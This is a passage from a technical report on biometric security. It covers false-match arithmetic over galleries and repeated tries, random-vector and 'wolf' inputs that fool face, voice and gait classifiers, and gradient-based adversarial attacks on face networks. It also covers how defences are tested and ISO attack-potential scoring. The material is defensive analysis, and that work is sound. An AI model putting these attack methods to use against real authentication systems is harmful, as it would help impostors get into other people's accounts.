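An attacker may not care whom he impersonates, and he may have more than one try. The earlier formula for a stranger's chance of matching at least one of *N* people covers a single try. With *k* tries, and if all comparisons are independent, the exponent becomes *Nk*:

$$P=1-(1-\text{FMR})^{Nk}$$

With an FMR of 0.0001, the formula gives:

| People who would do as a victim (*N*) | Tries (*k*) | Chance of at least one match |
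|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The same system accepts only one in 10,000 strangers who claim to be a specific person, but nearly two in three if they can match anyone in a gallery of 10,000. As long as the chance of success is small, it is close to *N* × *k* × FMR, where *N* is the gallery size, *k* is the number of tries and FMR is the false match rate. Doubling the gallery therefore helps the attacker as much as doubling the number of tries.

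In identification, one submission triggers all 10,000 comparisons, but in authentication the attacker must know the account names and submit the sample once to each of the 10,000 accounts. A limit on tries per account would not stop this attack, because each account receives only one try. Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, compare it to password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts.

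### How large can a gallery be?

Durbet and colleagues use the same calculation to find the largest gallery that a system can safely hold. Their attacker is an outsider who submits samples to an identification system, learns only whether each one matched, and is content to pass as anyone. They measure security by the median number of tries, *m*, within which half of all such attackers would succeed. Setting the chance of failure after *m* tries to one half gives

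$$(1-\text{FMR})^{Nm}=\tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx\frac{\ln 2}{N\cdot\text{FMR}}$$

If the operator wants the median to be at least *S* tries, the gallery can hold at most the "critical population":

$$N=\frac{\ln 2}{S\,(\text{FMR}+\text{FMR}^2)}$$

The squared term comes from a cautious approximation and hardly matters when the FMR is small. Solving for the FMR instead gives the "critical FMR", the highest rate that a gallery of *N* people can tolerate:

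$$\text{FMR}=\sqrt{\tfrac14+\frac{\ln 2}{N S}}-\tfrac12\;\approx\;\frac{\ln 2}{N S}$$

According to Durbet and colleagues, the reported false match rate (FMR) of widely used commercial systems is typically about one in a million. At that rate, a system can enrol at most 693 people if the median attacker is to need 1,000 tries. With a million people enrolled, the FMR would have to be about 7 in 10 billion to keep the median at 1,000 tries.

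They also compare biometrics with cryptography, which measures security in bits, where 128 bits means that an attacker needs about 2^128 tries. By their formula, a system with an FMR of one in a million provides about 19 bits with one person enrolled and about 16 bits with ten. They give the second figure as 10 bits, which does not follow from the formula. Reaching 128 bits with a billion people enrolled would require an FMR of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ by the formula, but they give 10⁻⁴⁵.

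Nobody could confirm that a system had reached either value. Comparing one sample from each of the world's eight billion people with everyone else's would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, and a single false match among them would already mean an FMR of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The cryptographic standard is also much stricter than most systems need. It is appropriate when an attacker has stolen a protected database and can test unlimited guesses on his own computer. A door that locks after five failures needs far fewer bits.

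A second critical population in the paper concerns collisions, meaning pairs of enrolled people who match each other. A gallery of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so under independence the chance of at least one collision is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^{N(N-1)/2}$$

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the chance that at least two enrolled people match each other passes 50% at about 1,200 people. The paper gives the number as about a hundred, but its formula yields only 0.5% for a hundred people. Such a collision lets one enrolled person pass as another without any attack, but its probability doesn't measure an outsider's chance of being accepted.

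### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that matches with different enrolled people are independent. Real matches are not, because every comparison uses the same sample from the attacker and some faces resemble many others. Suppose that one stranger in ten matches each enrolled person with probability 0.001 and the other nine never match anyone. The FMR is still 0.0001, but the chance that a random stranger matches someone in a gallery of 10,000 is about 10%, instead of the 63% the formulas give.

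Durbet and colleagues also show that, without assuming independence, the chance of success in one try lies between FMR and *N* × FMR. For *N* = 1,000 people and an FMR of 0.0001, that is between 0.01% and 10%. The independence formula gives 9.5%, close to the upper bound, so in a case like this it may greatly overstate the risk from ordinary strangers but can understate it only slightly.

Resemblances among the enrolled people matter too. Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023), in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, allow each enrolled person *i* a separate rate, which changes the chance of matching somebody in one try to

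$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-\text{FMR}_i)$$

This allows for people who are unusually easy to impersonate, but it still treats the comparisons as independent. If two enrolled people look alike, a stranger who matches one will often match the other, so the gallery is effectively smaller. The paper therefore warns against inferring the FPIR from the FMR. An operator who has measured the FPIR directly can use it as the chance of success in one try, without assuming anything about how the comparisons are related.

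The *k* in the formula counts unrelated samples, such as five different people or five artificial faces. If the same man shows the same face to the same camera five times, he will get nearly the same score each time, so five tries give him little more chance of success than one.

Finally, the attacker in these formulas is "non-adaptive", meaning he ignores the results of earlier tries. An attacker who uses each result to improve the next sample can do much better. Durbet and colleagues leave out adaptive attackers because their advantage depends on the particular system, so no general formula covers them.

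### Random numbers instead of faces

All these calculations assume that the chance of success in one comparison equals the FMR. That is reasonable if the attacker submits an ordinary face or voice, since testers measure the FMR on those. But an attacker who can bypass the camera or microphone and send data directly to the software can submit anything.

In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tested what happens when an attacker submits random numbers. The attacker knows the victim's username, the number of features in a vector and the range of each feature, but nothing about the victim's face or the type of classifier. The system answers only "accept" or "reject".

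The systems in this study do not compare a sample with a stored reference. Instead, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each user on that user's feature vectors and a roughly equal number from other people. Such a classifier divides the space of all possible vectors into two parts. The part that it accepts is the acceptance region. With *n* features, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the region is

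$$A_f=\{x\in[0,1]^n : f(x)=\text{accept}\}$$

The whole space has volume 1, so the volume of the acceptance region equals the chance that the classifier accepts a vector chosen uniformly at random.

An example from the paper shows why this chance can exceed the FMR. Suppose there is only one feature, the victim's samples all lie below 0.5, and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on these samples, yet it accepts half of all random numbers. The FMR is measured only on other people's samples, so it doesn't reflect how much of the space without any samples the classifier accepts.

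With hundreds of features, almost all of the feature space contains no training examples. In the face data, a user's own samples covered on average about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the volume, and other people's covered about 10⁻⁵⁵. Almost every random vector therefore falls in an empty region, where training does not penalise a classifier for accepting it.

Zhao and colleagues built 16 systems from four kinds of biometric data and four kinds of classifier. The data covered the gait of 30 people, the touchscreen swipes of 35, the faces of 100 and the voices of 118. Two of the classifiers were support vector machines (SVMs), which place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side; a linear SVM draws a flat boundary and a radial SVM a curved one. The others were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a deep neural network. The researchers tried a million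 random vectors on each user's classifier. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the FMR and the second is the success rate of random vectors, both at or near the equal error rate:

| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16% / 24% | 14% / 18% | 9% / 3% | 21.5% / 20% |
| Touch | 32.5% / 49% | 26.5% / 41% | 21% / 23% | 32.5% / 30% |
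| Face | 5% / 15% | 4% / 1% | 3% / 78% | 9.5% / 10% |
| Voice | 3% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 11.5% / 8% |

Random vectors had a higher success rate than the FMR in nine of the 16 systems. In the most striking case, face recognition with a random forest, the FMR was 3% but random vectors succeeded 78% of the time. The touch systems did poorly on both measures, partly because they based each decision on a single swipe, whereas earlier research had obtained lower error rates by averaging several.

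These averages hide large differences between users. The random forest for voices accepted 1% of random vectors on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user. That user's equal error rate was still only about 10%. An attacker who can choose among many accounts can succeed if just one of them is this vulnerable.

A stricter threshold also does not always help. For the SVMs, and in some cases for the neural networks, the acceptance rate of random vectors stayed fairly flat as the threshold changed, so an operator could lower the FMR and leave this attack almost as successful as before. For random forests, the acceptance rate fell markedly as the threshold rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees in a forest tend to split their votes in empty space, so random vectors rarely get a large majority.

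In a simulation of 50 users with 50 features each, making one user's samples increasingly variable raised that user's error rates only slightly, but the acceptance region grew until it filled nearly the whole feature space. This happened with all four kinds of classifier. More variation among the other users shrank the region, because their samples then covered more of the space and the classifier learned to reject inputs there.

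### Feature vectors and raw inputs

The 78% acceptance rate applies only if the attacker can submit feature vectors, for example where a phone computes the vector and sends it to a server for the decision. If the server accepts only images, the face network computes the features from the attacker's image. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of access with 100,000 images of random pixels. The random forest that accepted 78% of random vectors accepted only 2% of these images, below its FMR of 3%. The radial SVM accepted 9% of the images, compared with 1% of random vectors.

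The two kinds of access give different results because the network maps random images to a tiny part of the feature space, about 5 × 10⁻³⁹⁰ of its volume. This part lay outside the user's own region. The success of random images depends on whether this part falls inside the acceptance region, which is hard to predict from the region's total size.

Even the 2% and 9% figures apply only if the attacker has bypassed the front end, because a face detector would find no face in random pixels. Zhao and colleagues skipped the alignment step for the same reason, and they note that their attack applies only after the attacker has got past the spoofing and liveness checks.

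Their defence fills the empty space with examples to reject. For each user, they generated artificial vectors from a beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with its shape adjusted to the user's average value for each feature. They added as many of these as there were genuine samples and labelled them as impostors. The success rate of random vectors then fell below the FMR in 14 of the 16 systems according to the paper's results table, but in all 16 according to its text. The exceptions in the table were the linear SVMs for faces and voices. The defence caused little loss of accuracy, as the FMR rose in only three systems, by at most 5 percentage points, and stayed the same or fell in the other 13.

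The artificial vectors did little against random images, because they were unlikely to land in the tiny region that such images occupy. Zhao and colleagues therefore also added feature vectors computed from random images to the training data. The results for the face systems were as follows:

| Classifier | Random vectors, before and after | Random images, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 15% → 11% | 12% → 0% |
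| Radial SVM | 1% → 1% | 9% → 0% |
| Random forest | 78% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| Neural network | 10% → 4% | 10% → 3% |

This defence needed two sets of training examples, which suggests that it works mainly against the kinds of input it was trained on. An attacker who submitted a third kind of meaningless input might still succeed.

The more common systems compare a new vector with a stored one and accept it only if the two are close enough, so their acceptance region is small. When Zhao and colleagues tried cosine similarity on simulated data, it accepted almost no random vectors, though its equal error rate was higher than that of the trained classifiers. The test involved only 50 simulated users, but its result agrees with earlier theoretical work. The 78% is therefore evidence about classifiers trained separately for each user, and should not be used to predict the success rate against a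 typical face recognition system.

### The input that matches the most people

A small acceptance region for each person is still no protection if the regions of many people overlap. An input in the overlap would match all of them. Une, Otsuka and Imai, in *Wolf Attack Probability* (2007), call such an input a "wolf" and propose measuring a system by the best one available. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the success rate of the single input that matches the largest share of people:

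$$\text{WAP}=\max_{w}\;\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N}\Pr[\text{the system accepts }w\text{ as person }v]$$

The maximum covers every possible input *w*, including objects and signals that don't come from a human body. Suppose testers compare the faces of four strangers with four enrolled people and find one false match in the 16 comparisons, an FMR of 6.25%. If some artificial pattern matches three of the four enrolled people, the WAP is at least 75%. The artificial faces in the earlier discussion of identification with several tries are wolves because each one matches many people.

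Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, describe an attacker who knows everything about the algorithms but nothing about the victim's biometric sample. This attacker is much better informed than one who submits random numbers. The paper also shows that the WAP cannot be lower than the false acceptance rate in any system that accepts rightful users at least as often as strangers. This is because the false acceptance rate is an average over ordinary people's samples, and the best input must do at least as well as the average.

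Une and colleagues found an input that falsely matched every template in one finger-vein recognition algorithm, at any threshold. The system's wolf attack probability (WAP) was therefore 100%, however low its false match rate (FMR) was.

Wolves also make targeted attacks harder to interpret. An altered face that matches its target may also match a great many other people, so the match alone doesn't show that the attacker has captured something specific to the target. Comparing the face with enrolled people who were not targets would show whether the match is specific. Testers cannot try every possible input, so the best wolf they find gives only a lower bound on the WAP.

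As a remedy, Inuma and colleagues propose replacing the single threshold with a separate one for each input. Their systems measure distance instead of similarity. For each submitted vector, the system would choose the largest distance within which fewer than a share *δ* of all users' templates lie. An input close to many templates would then face a stricter threshold, and no input could match more than a share *δ* of people on average. The proof assumes that the operator knows exactly how the distances from every possible input are distributed, so wolves can still exist if the operator's estimate is wrong. An existing iris recognition method by John Daugman partly does this by tightening the threshold when eyelids or reflections leave fewer bits of the iris code to compare, since two short codes agree by chance more easily than two long ones. Inuma and colleagues argue that this is not always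 enough, because the method treats the bits as independent and equally informative, and an attacker may know more accurately than the system which inputs lie close to many templates.

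## What can an attacker know, and what does a white-box success rate measure?

The attacker who submits random numbers knows almost nothing about the system. The one whom Inuma and colleagues describe knows every algorithm but nothing about the victim. Most studies reduce such differences to a single label, usually "white-box" or "black-box". In biometrics, however, at least seven separate things are worth knowing, and an attacker may have any combination of them:

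| What the attacker may know | What it lets him do |
|---|---|
| The feature extractor (the network's architecture and weights) | Compute the feature vector of any image, and how each pixel affects it |
| The training data | Train a similar network of his own |
| The preprocessing (detection, alignment, resizing) | Predict what part of his picture reaches the network, and in what form |
| The threshold | Tell when an altered sample is good enough |
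| The victim's template, enrolled photograph or other samples | Aim at the right point among the feature vectors |
| The defences | Prepare a sample that also gets past them |
| The system's answers | Check his attempts and correct them |

For a dodger, the fifth row concerns his own reference.

*A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) ranks four of these by how hard they are to steal. It ranks the database of enrolled faces as the hardest, because only system engineers and database administrators can reach it. Defences come second and the network third, since outside contractors and cloud suppliers may see the code, and many systems use a network that anyone can download. An ordinary picture of the victim is the easiest to get. This order suits a bank's login page better than some other systems. A company that has trained its own network may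 guard the weights as closely as the database, while a face search engine may have built its gallery from public web pages. A dodger may already have his own enrolled picture in his passport.

### One label, different attackers

The same paper presents MTADV, an attack that can make one altered face match several people or fool several systems. Its labels depend on the network and the enrolled photograph together, whereas most papers, like this report, consider only the network:

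| What the attacker has | Usual label | Label in the MTADV paper |
|---|---|---|
| The network and the enrolled photograph | White-box | White-box |
| The network and another photograph of the victim | White-box | Gray-box |
| The enrolled photograph but not the network | Black-box | Black-box |
| Another photograph but not the network | Black-box | None |

The MTADV scheme has no label for the attacker in the bottom row, who is probably the most common kind outside a laboratory.

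The photograph matters because the system compares the altered face with the enrolled picture *e*, while the attacker can only aim at the picture *p* that he has. If *f* is the feature extractor and *x′* the altered face, the triangle inequality limits how far off he can be:

$$\lVert f(x')-f(e)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x')-f(p)\rVert+\lVert f(p)-f(e)\rVert$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues give a distance threshold of roughly 0.6 for FaceNet. If an altered face lies 0.1 from the attacker's picture, and that picture lies 0.4 from the enrolled one, the altered face is at most 0.5 from the enrolled one and the attack is certain to succeed. If the attacker's picture instead lies 0.55 from the enrolled one, the altered face could be as far as 0.65 from it, and the attack may fail. Even an altered face with exactly the same features as the attacker's picture would succeed only as often as that picture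 matches, which for typical pictures of the victim is 1 − FNMR.

In *RobFR*, Yang and colleagues use "white-box" in the usual sense, but their black-box attacker has two advantages that the term "black-box" does not imply. In all their tests, the attack targets the same picture that the system then compares with the altered face, so a black-box impersonator lacks the network but has the victim's enrolled photograph. The alteration is also made after software has detected, aligned and cropped the face, so neither detection nor alignment can disturb it.

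### Success as a function of the exposed data

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Authentication, Privacy and Reusability Across Secure Biometric Systems*, Wang, Rane and colleagues (2011) specify which data the attacker has seen instead of using such labels. They ask how well the best possible attack with those data would do.

One kind of system they study, the secure sketch, avoids storing a readable template. It turns the biometric into a string of *n* bits and stores only *m* parity bits, each recording whether a certain group of the *n* bits contains an odd number of ones. When someone tries to log in, the system uses the parity bits to estimate how much the new sample differs from the enrolled one. A two-factor version also gives the user a secret key on a smart card and uses it to scramble the stored bits.

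Let *A* be the enrolled biometric, *S* the stored data and *K* the key, and let 𝒱 be whichever of these the attacker has seen. The "successful attack rate" is

$$P_{SA}(\mathcal V)=\max_{\text{attacks using only }\mathcal V}\Pr[\text{the system accepts}]$$

If 𝒱 is empty, this becomes what Wang, Rane and colleagues call the false acceptance rate, $P_{FA}$. Here, however, that rate is for the best input an attacker could choose blindly, so it is in effect the wolf attack probability.

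For secure sketches, the analysis gives these rates:

| Exposed data | System without a key | Two-factor system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $P_{FA}$ | $P_{FA}$ |
| Key | – | $P_{FA}$ |
| Enrolled biometric | 100% | $P_{FA}$ |
| Enrolled biometric and key | – | 100% |
| Stored data | 100% | 100% |

A small invented example shows how the result in the bottom row is possible even though the stored data do not contain the biometric. Suppose the victim's biometric is 101, and the system stores two parity bits, which record whether the first two bits differ and whether the last two differ. Both pairs differ, so the system stores 11. If it accepts any sample that gives the same parity bits, a blind guess succeeds one time in four. An attacker who has read the stored data can submit 010, which also gives 11, and the system accepts it even though it differs from the victim's biometric in every bit.

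In the two-factor system, the attacker can do the same by choosing a false sample and a false key that together fit the stored data. The stored data alone reveal nothing about the biometric, yet knowing them raises the attacker's success rate to 100%. How much a leak reveals about the victim is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker.

The rise can be enormous. Wang, Rane and colleagues prove that

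$$P_{FA}\le 2^{-(m-n\,h(\tau))}$$

where *τ* is the share of differing bits that the system tolerates and *h* is the binary entropy function. With 1,000 biometric bits, 700 parity bits and a tolerance of 10%, *h*(0.1) is about 0.47, and a blind attacker succeeds with a probability of at most about 2⁻²³¹. Once the stored data leak, the rate is 1.

Both figures come from an idealised model that treats the biometric bits as independent and evenly balanced, which real ones generally are not. The model sets no limit on the attacker's computing power, so it leaves out the cryptographic hash that many practical systems also check. In the three-bit example, a hash check would reject 010, because its hash would not match that of 101.

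A more general theorem covers every two-factor system, whatever codes it uses. An attacker who knows the stored data can succeed at least as often as the rightful user, so $P_{SA}(S)\ge 1-P_{FR}$, where $P_{FR}$ is the false rejection rate. The attacker can do this by drawing a sample and key at random from the distribution of the rightful user's sample and key given those stored data. The system then receives the same mix of inputs as it would from rightful users, so it accepts them equally often. The theorem does not account for the time needed to find such inputs, which may be impossibly long in practice.

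### Why extra knowledge cannot lower the best rate

The same definition works for the other components of knowledge if 𝒱 also includes the weights, the threshold or the details of a defence. For a fixed system, goal and set of permitted alterations, it has a simple consequence:

$$\mathcal V\subseteq\mathcal V'\quad\Rightarrow\quad P_{SA}(\mathcal V)\le P_{SA}(\mathcal V')$$

Suppose one attacker knows the threshold and another knows both the threshold and the weights. The second can ignore the weights and do whatever the first does, so his best attack is at least as good as the first attacker's.

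The value of a piece of knowledge depends on what else the attacker has. In the two-factor system, neither the enrolled biometric nor the key helps on its own, but together they guarantee success. A study therefore cannot measure the value of each component separately and add up the results. For instance, Tong and colleagues vary knowledge of the architecture and of the training data in *FACESEC*, and the effect of knowing both has to be tested directly.

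The inequality applies to the best possible attack, but an experiment measures one particular attack, and a better-informed attacker may use a worse method. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker could send feature vectors straight to the classifier, but in seven of the 16 systems, the random vectors he sent succeeded less often than strangers' ordinary samples. He could have done better in those systems by sending a stranger's vector.

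Unequal conditions can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues allowed their iterative attacks 100 steps in the black-box tests but gave most of them only 20 in the white-box tests. A defence can also distort the information that a white-box attack relies on. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack on the same samples with the same budget, the white-box attack was not the best available, unless the difference is due to chance. Testers can avoid this by trying both attacks and counting an attempt as successful if either works, but the result is the success rate of an attacker who knows which one worked or who may submit both.

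### What gradients give the attacker

In *RobFR*, a cropped face is 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 37,632 numbers, each from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the weights can compute how much a slight increase in each number would change the distance between two faces' feature vectors. These rates of change form the gradient, and a single pass back through the network gives all of them. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the gradient from the system's outputs or use one computed on another network.

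Suppose a study's perturbation budget allows each number to change by at most *ε*. If *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient for number *j* and *δ<sub>j</sub>* the change the attacker makes to it, the distance *D* changes by approximately

$$\Delta D\approx\sum_j g_j\,\delta_j,\qquad\text{which can be as large as }\;\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$$

Many tiny contributions can add up to a large shift in distance. If changing one number by one brightness level shifts the distance by 0.00002, then changing all 37,632 numbers by one level, each in the helpful direction, shifts it by about 0.75. Yang and colleagues use squared distance, which is 2 for two vectors at right angles. For ShuffleNetV1, one of their networks, a distance below 1.619 counts as a match. A shift of 0.75 would take an unrelated face well below that threshold, and nobody would notice a change of one level in 255.

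The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and attacks handle this differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and makes the whole change in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) also works in steps, but it looks for the smallest change that crosses the threshold, so it uses knowledge of the threshold as well as the weights.

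### Why the budget carries the information

Any attack succeeds if the budget is large enough. An impersonator could change every pixel of his picture to match the victim's, and a dodger could turn his picture into someone else's. With a budget of zero, the success rate is the baseline for unaltered samples. Between these extremes, white-box rates usually rise quickly, and at a large budget most undefended networks are near 100%, so the rate no longer distinguishes one network from another.

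A curve of success against budget does. For each attempt *k*, let *ε<sub>k</sub>* be the smallest budget at which the attack works. The success rate at budget *ε* is the share of attempts that need no more than that:

$$\text{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\varepsilon_k\le\varepsilon]$$

Suppose five attempts on system P need budgets of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.0, and five on system Q need 1.5, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.8.

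| Budget | Success rate, P | Success rate, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Testing at a budget of 4 shows no difference between the systems, but Q's median of 2.6 is more than twice P's 1.2. The median is the budget at which about half of the attacks succeed.

To find each minimum budget, Yang and colleagues raise the budget until the attack succeeds, then halve the range ten times. Halving is reliable only if an attack that works at one budget also works at any larger one. This is true of the best possible attack, which need not use its whole budget, but FGSM always does, so it can overshoot and fail at a larger budget.

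Yang and colleagues tested 15 face networks without special defences, using BIM with a limit on the largest change to any pixel value. The median change needed ranged across the networks from 1.06 to 1.78 brightness levels for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. Their transfer tests used a budget of 8. A white-box test with that budget would very probably give rates close to 100% for all 15 networks, and so would not show the almost twofold difference in their medians for impersonation.

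The medians also cast doubt on one of the paper's general conclusions, that impersonation is harder than dodging. Under C&W, impersonation needed a smaller alteration than dodging for 14 of the 15 networks, all but FaceNet. Thresholds explain part of this, since they were chosen to give the best accuracy instead of a very low FMR. Converted to cosine similarity, ShuffleNetV1's threshold is only 0.19, which an impersonator can reach easily, while FaceNet's is 0.42. But thresholds don't explain everything, because AM-IR has a threshold of 0.46 and was still easier to attack by impersonation.

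### When a low rate reflects a weak attack

A white-box rate is the success rate of one attack, so it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker with that knowledge could achieve. *RobFR* contains a striking example. The table shows the median alteration needed for dodging, this time measured as the root-mean-square change across all the numbers in the picture:

| Network | FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|
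| The 15 undefended networks | 0.73–1.53 | 0.54–0.85 |
| With JPEG compression of the input | 2.46 | 0.75 |
| With random resizing and padding | 4.50 | 1.86 |
| With adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 4.14 | 2.06 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it might be expected to remove a faint pattern. It works well against FGSM, which needs a larger alteration than for any undefended network, but it offers no clear protection against C&W, which needs an alteration of 0.75, within the range for undefended networks. With a budget of 1.5, FGSM would succeed in fewer than half its attempts on the defended system and C&W in more than half.

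Random resizing appears more robust, but 1.86 is only what the strongest attack in the study needed. Randomness makes gradients unreliable, and an attack designed to account for the randomness might need less.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered faces as well as ordinary ones, resisted every attack in the study better than the undefended networks did, but the margin depends on how the budget is measured. PGD-AT trained the network against alterations of up to 8 levels per number. When the budget limited the largest change, the median for dodging with BIM was 10.34, six to ten times the undefended values. When the budget limited the root-mean-square change, the median under C&W was only about two to four times as high. The defence also reduced accuracy without an attack to 91.3%, compared with 98.2% to 99.7% for the undefended networks, and few operators would accept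 that accuracy for door access or payments.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

If an attacker doesn't know about a defence, a low success rate may show only that the defence surprised him. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this surprise in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*. Their system recognises people by how they move a computer mouse through a fixed sequence of ten movements. As a defence, they placed a filter in front of the authenticator that passes on only the few movements it rates as most reliable and hardest to imitate.

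The data came from 21 people. Qin and colleagues trained a separate authenticator for each of 18 users and made the other three people the attackers. An attack replaced one of the attacker's ten movements with a computed one, plus random noise to represent a person's imperfect imitation of it. In one scenario the attacker knew the authenticator but not the filter, and chose the movement that best fooled the authenticator. In the other he also knew which movements the filter would keep, and chose among those. Qin and colleagues report how often the system caught the attack. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the success rates:

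| Movements kept | Success, filter unknown | Success, filter known | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6% | 61.6% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 32.6% | 68.4% | 75.1% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 53.7% | 71.6% | 85.1% |

When the filter kept two movements, knowledge of the filter more than doubled the attacker's success rate. The uninformed attacker often perfected a movement that the filter then discarded. The gap was smaller when the filter kept five movements, because it was more likely to keep the one he had chosen.

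This changes how the defence compares with others. With adversarial training, attacks succeeded 80.5% of the time and the classifier's accuracy was 87.6%. With the two-movement filter, the attack success rate was 53 percentage points lower than with adversarial training if the attacker didn't know about the filter, but only 19 points lower if he did. With three, four or five movements and an informed attacker, the improvement was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level that Qin and colleagues chose.

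The system's accuracy was only 70.2%, so it may also have accepted many attackers without any computed movement, and the 27.6% probably includes some ordinary false matches. The 61.6% may understate what an informed attacker can do, because the attacker chose only among movements designed to fool the authenticator. Movements designed to fool both the filter and the authenticator might have succeeded more often. Wang, Wang and colleagues take that approach with MTADV, which can treat a defence as one more system for the altered face to fool.

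Qin and colleagues argue that a defence that works against an attacker with full access should also work against one with less. The inequality above supports this argument if the test used something close to the best attack. A black-box attack may still defeat a defence that has survived only a weak white-box attack.

### Attack potential

Security evaluators start from an attack that works and estimate the effort and resources someone would need to carry it out, including those needed to find out how the system works. They call the total the attack potential. ISO/IEC 19989-3, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), applies this method to the detection of masks, printed photographs and other presentation attacks, and includes an annex with sample calculations. A revision began in March 2026, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards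 institute.

*On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a conference presentation, gives a scale of this kind. Knowledge of the system scores 0 points if it is public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive and 11 if critical. The other factors are time (up to 19 points), the window of opportunity (up to 10), equipment (up to 9) and expertise (up to 8). Three months of work scores 10, one point less than critical knowledge. The presentation also calls for guidelines on what makes an attacker "proficient" or "expert", since without them two laboratories could give the same attack different scores.

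Adding the points makes sense even though the benefits of knowledge are not additive. In the two-factor system, the biometric and the key are each useless alone, but an attacker who needs both must still do the work of obtaining both.

The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 includes a version of IAPAR, the rate at which a system accepts impostors' attacks, for attacks of a given potential. This links attack potential to how often attacks work, which potential alone does not measure. A 5% rate is more serious if the attacks needed only public information and an afternoon than if they needed a stolen network and six months.

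### What the draft standard on injected data adds

Most of the white-box studies described here alter an image file and feed it straight to the network, so they fall outside the scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25456, will cover such attacks. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts its features, for example with a deepfake video sent through a virtual webcam. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that publication of the standard is planned for 2027, so the points below may still change.

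The draft scores each of seven factors twice. The discovery score reflects the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and the exploitation score reflects the effort of repeating it under real conditions. The draft also introduces a separation between knowledge of the system and access to the victim's biometric. Knowledge of the system scores up to 6 points for discovery and 5 for exploitation, while access to the biometric scores up to 8 for each. A face or a voice usually scores 0, because the attacker can find a sample online, but an iris image that requires the victim's full cooperation scores 8.

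In a hypothetical scoring example, an expert takes six days to develop an attack on a website that checks selfies, using network weights that only a small team at the developer can see. A layperson can then repeat the attack in under an hour with the expert's script.

| Factor | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
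| Access to the system | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's biometric | 0 | 0 |
| Human supervision | 0 | 0 |

The total of 12 puts this attack in the "Basic" category, which runs from 10 to 19 points. If the website used a network that anyone could download, the total would be 8, below the lowest category, although the attack would succeed just as often. Knowledge scores nothing for exploitation because ISO/IEC expect the script to include whatever the expert learned, so the weights have to leak only once. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* point out that an attacker who can inject false data into a system once can do so again at volume.

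A product fails the evaluation if an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds. At the "Substantial" level, which covers attacks rated up to 39 points, both versions of the invented attack would make the website fail. An attack rated 40 points or more would not, and the evaluators would record it as a residual risk.

The draft's metrics cover only rightful users. The laboratory must run at least 300 genuine transactions, and ISO/IEC recommend that the system wrongly reject no more than 15% of them. Because the metrics include no attack success rate, an attack that works one time in fifty could count as heavily against a product as one that always works, although evaluators should consider any limit on the number of tries when they score access to the system.

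The laboratory may use source code, design documents or even secret keys to find a weakness within the time available, as long as it accounts for that help in the score. It can therefore search with a white-box attacker's knowledge and still estimate how difficult the attack would be for someone who had to obtain that knowledge first.

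## Why do attacks prepared on a substitute model succeed less often?

In the black-box transfer setting, an attacker computes an alteration on a surrogate model and then uses it against the target. The attack transfers if the alteration also fools the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the attack. The attacker therefore can't tell whether the alteration works until he uses it.

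Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, and Kilany and Mahfouz describe a "semi-white-box" attack. The attacker trains an image generator against a network they can inspect, then uses the generator to alter faces without further access to that network. The resulting success rate is in effect a white-box rate if that network was the target, and a transfer rate if it was a different one.

### How much of an alteration carries over

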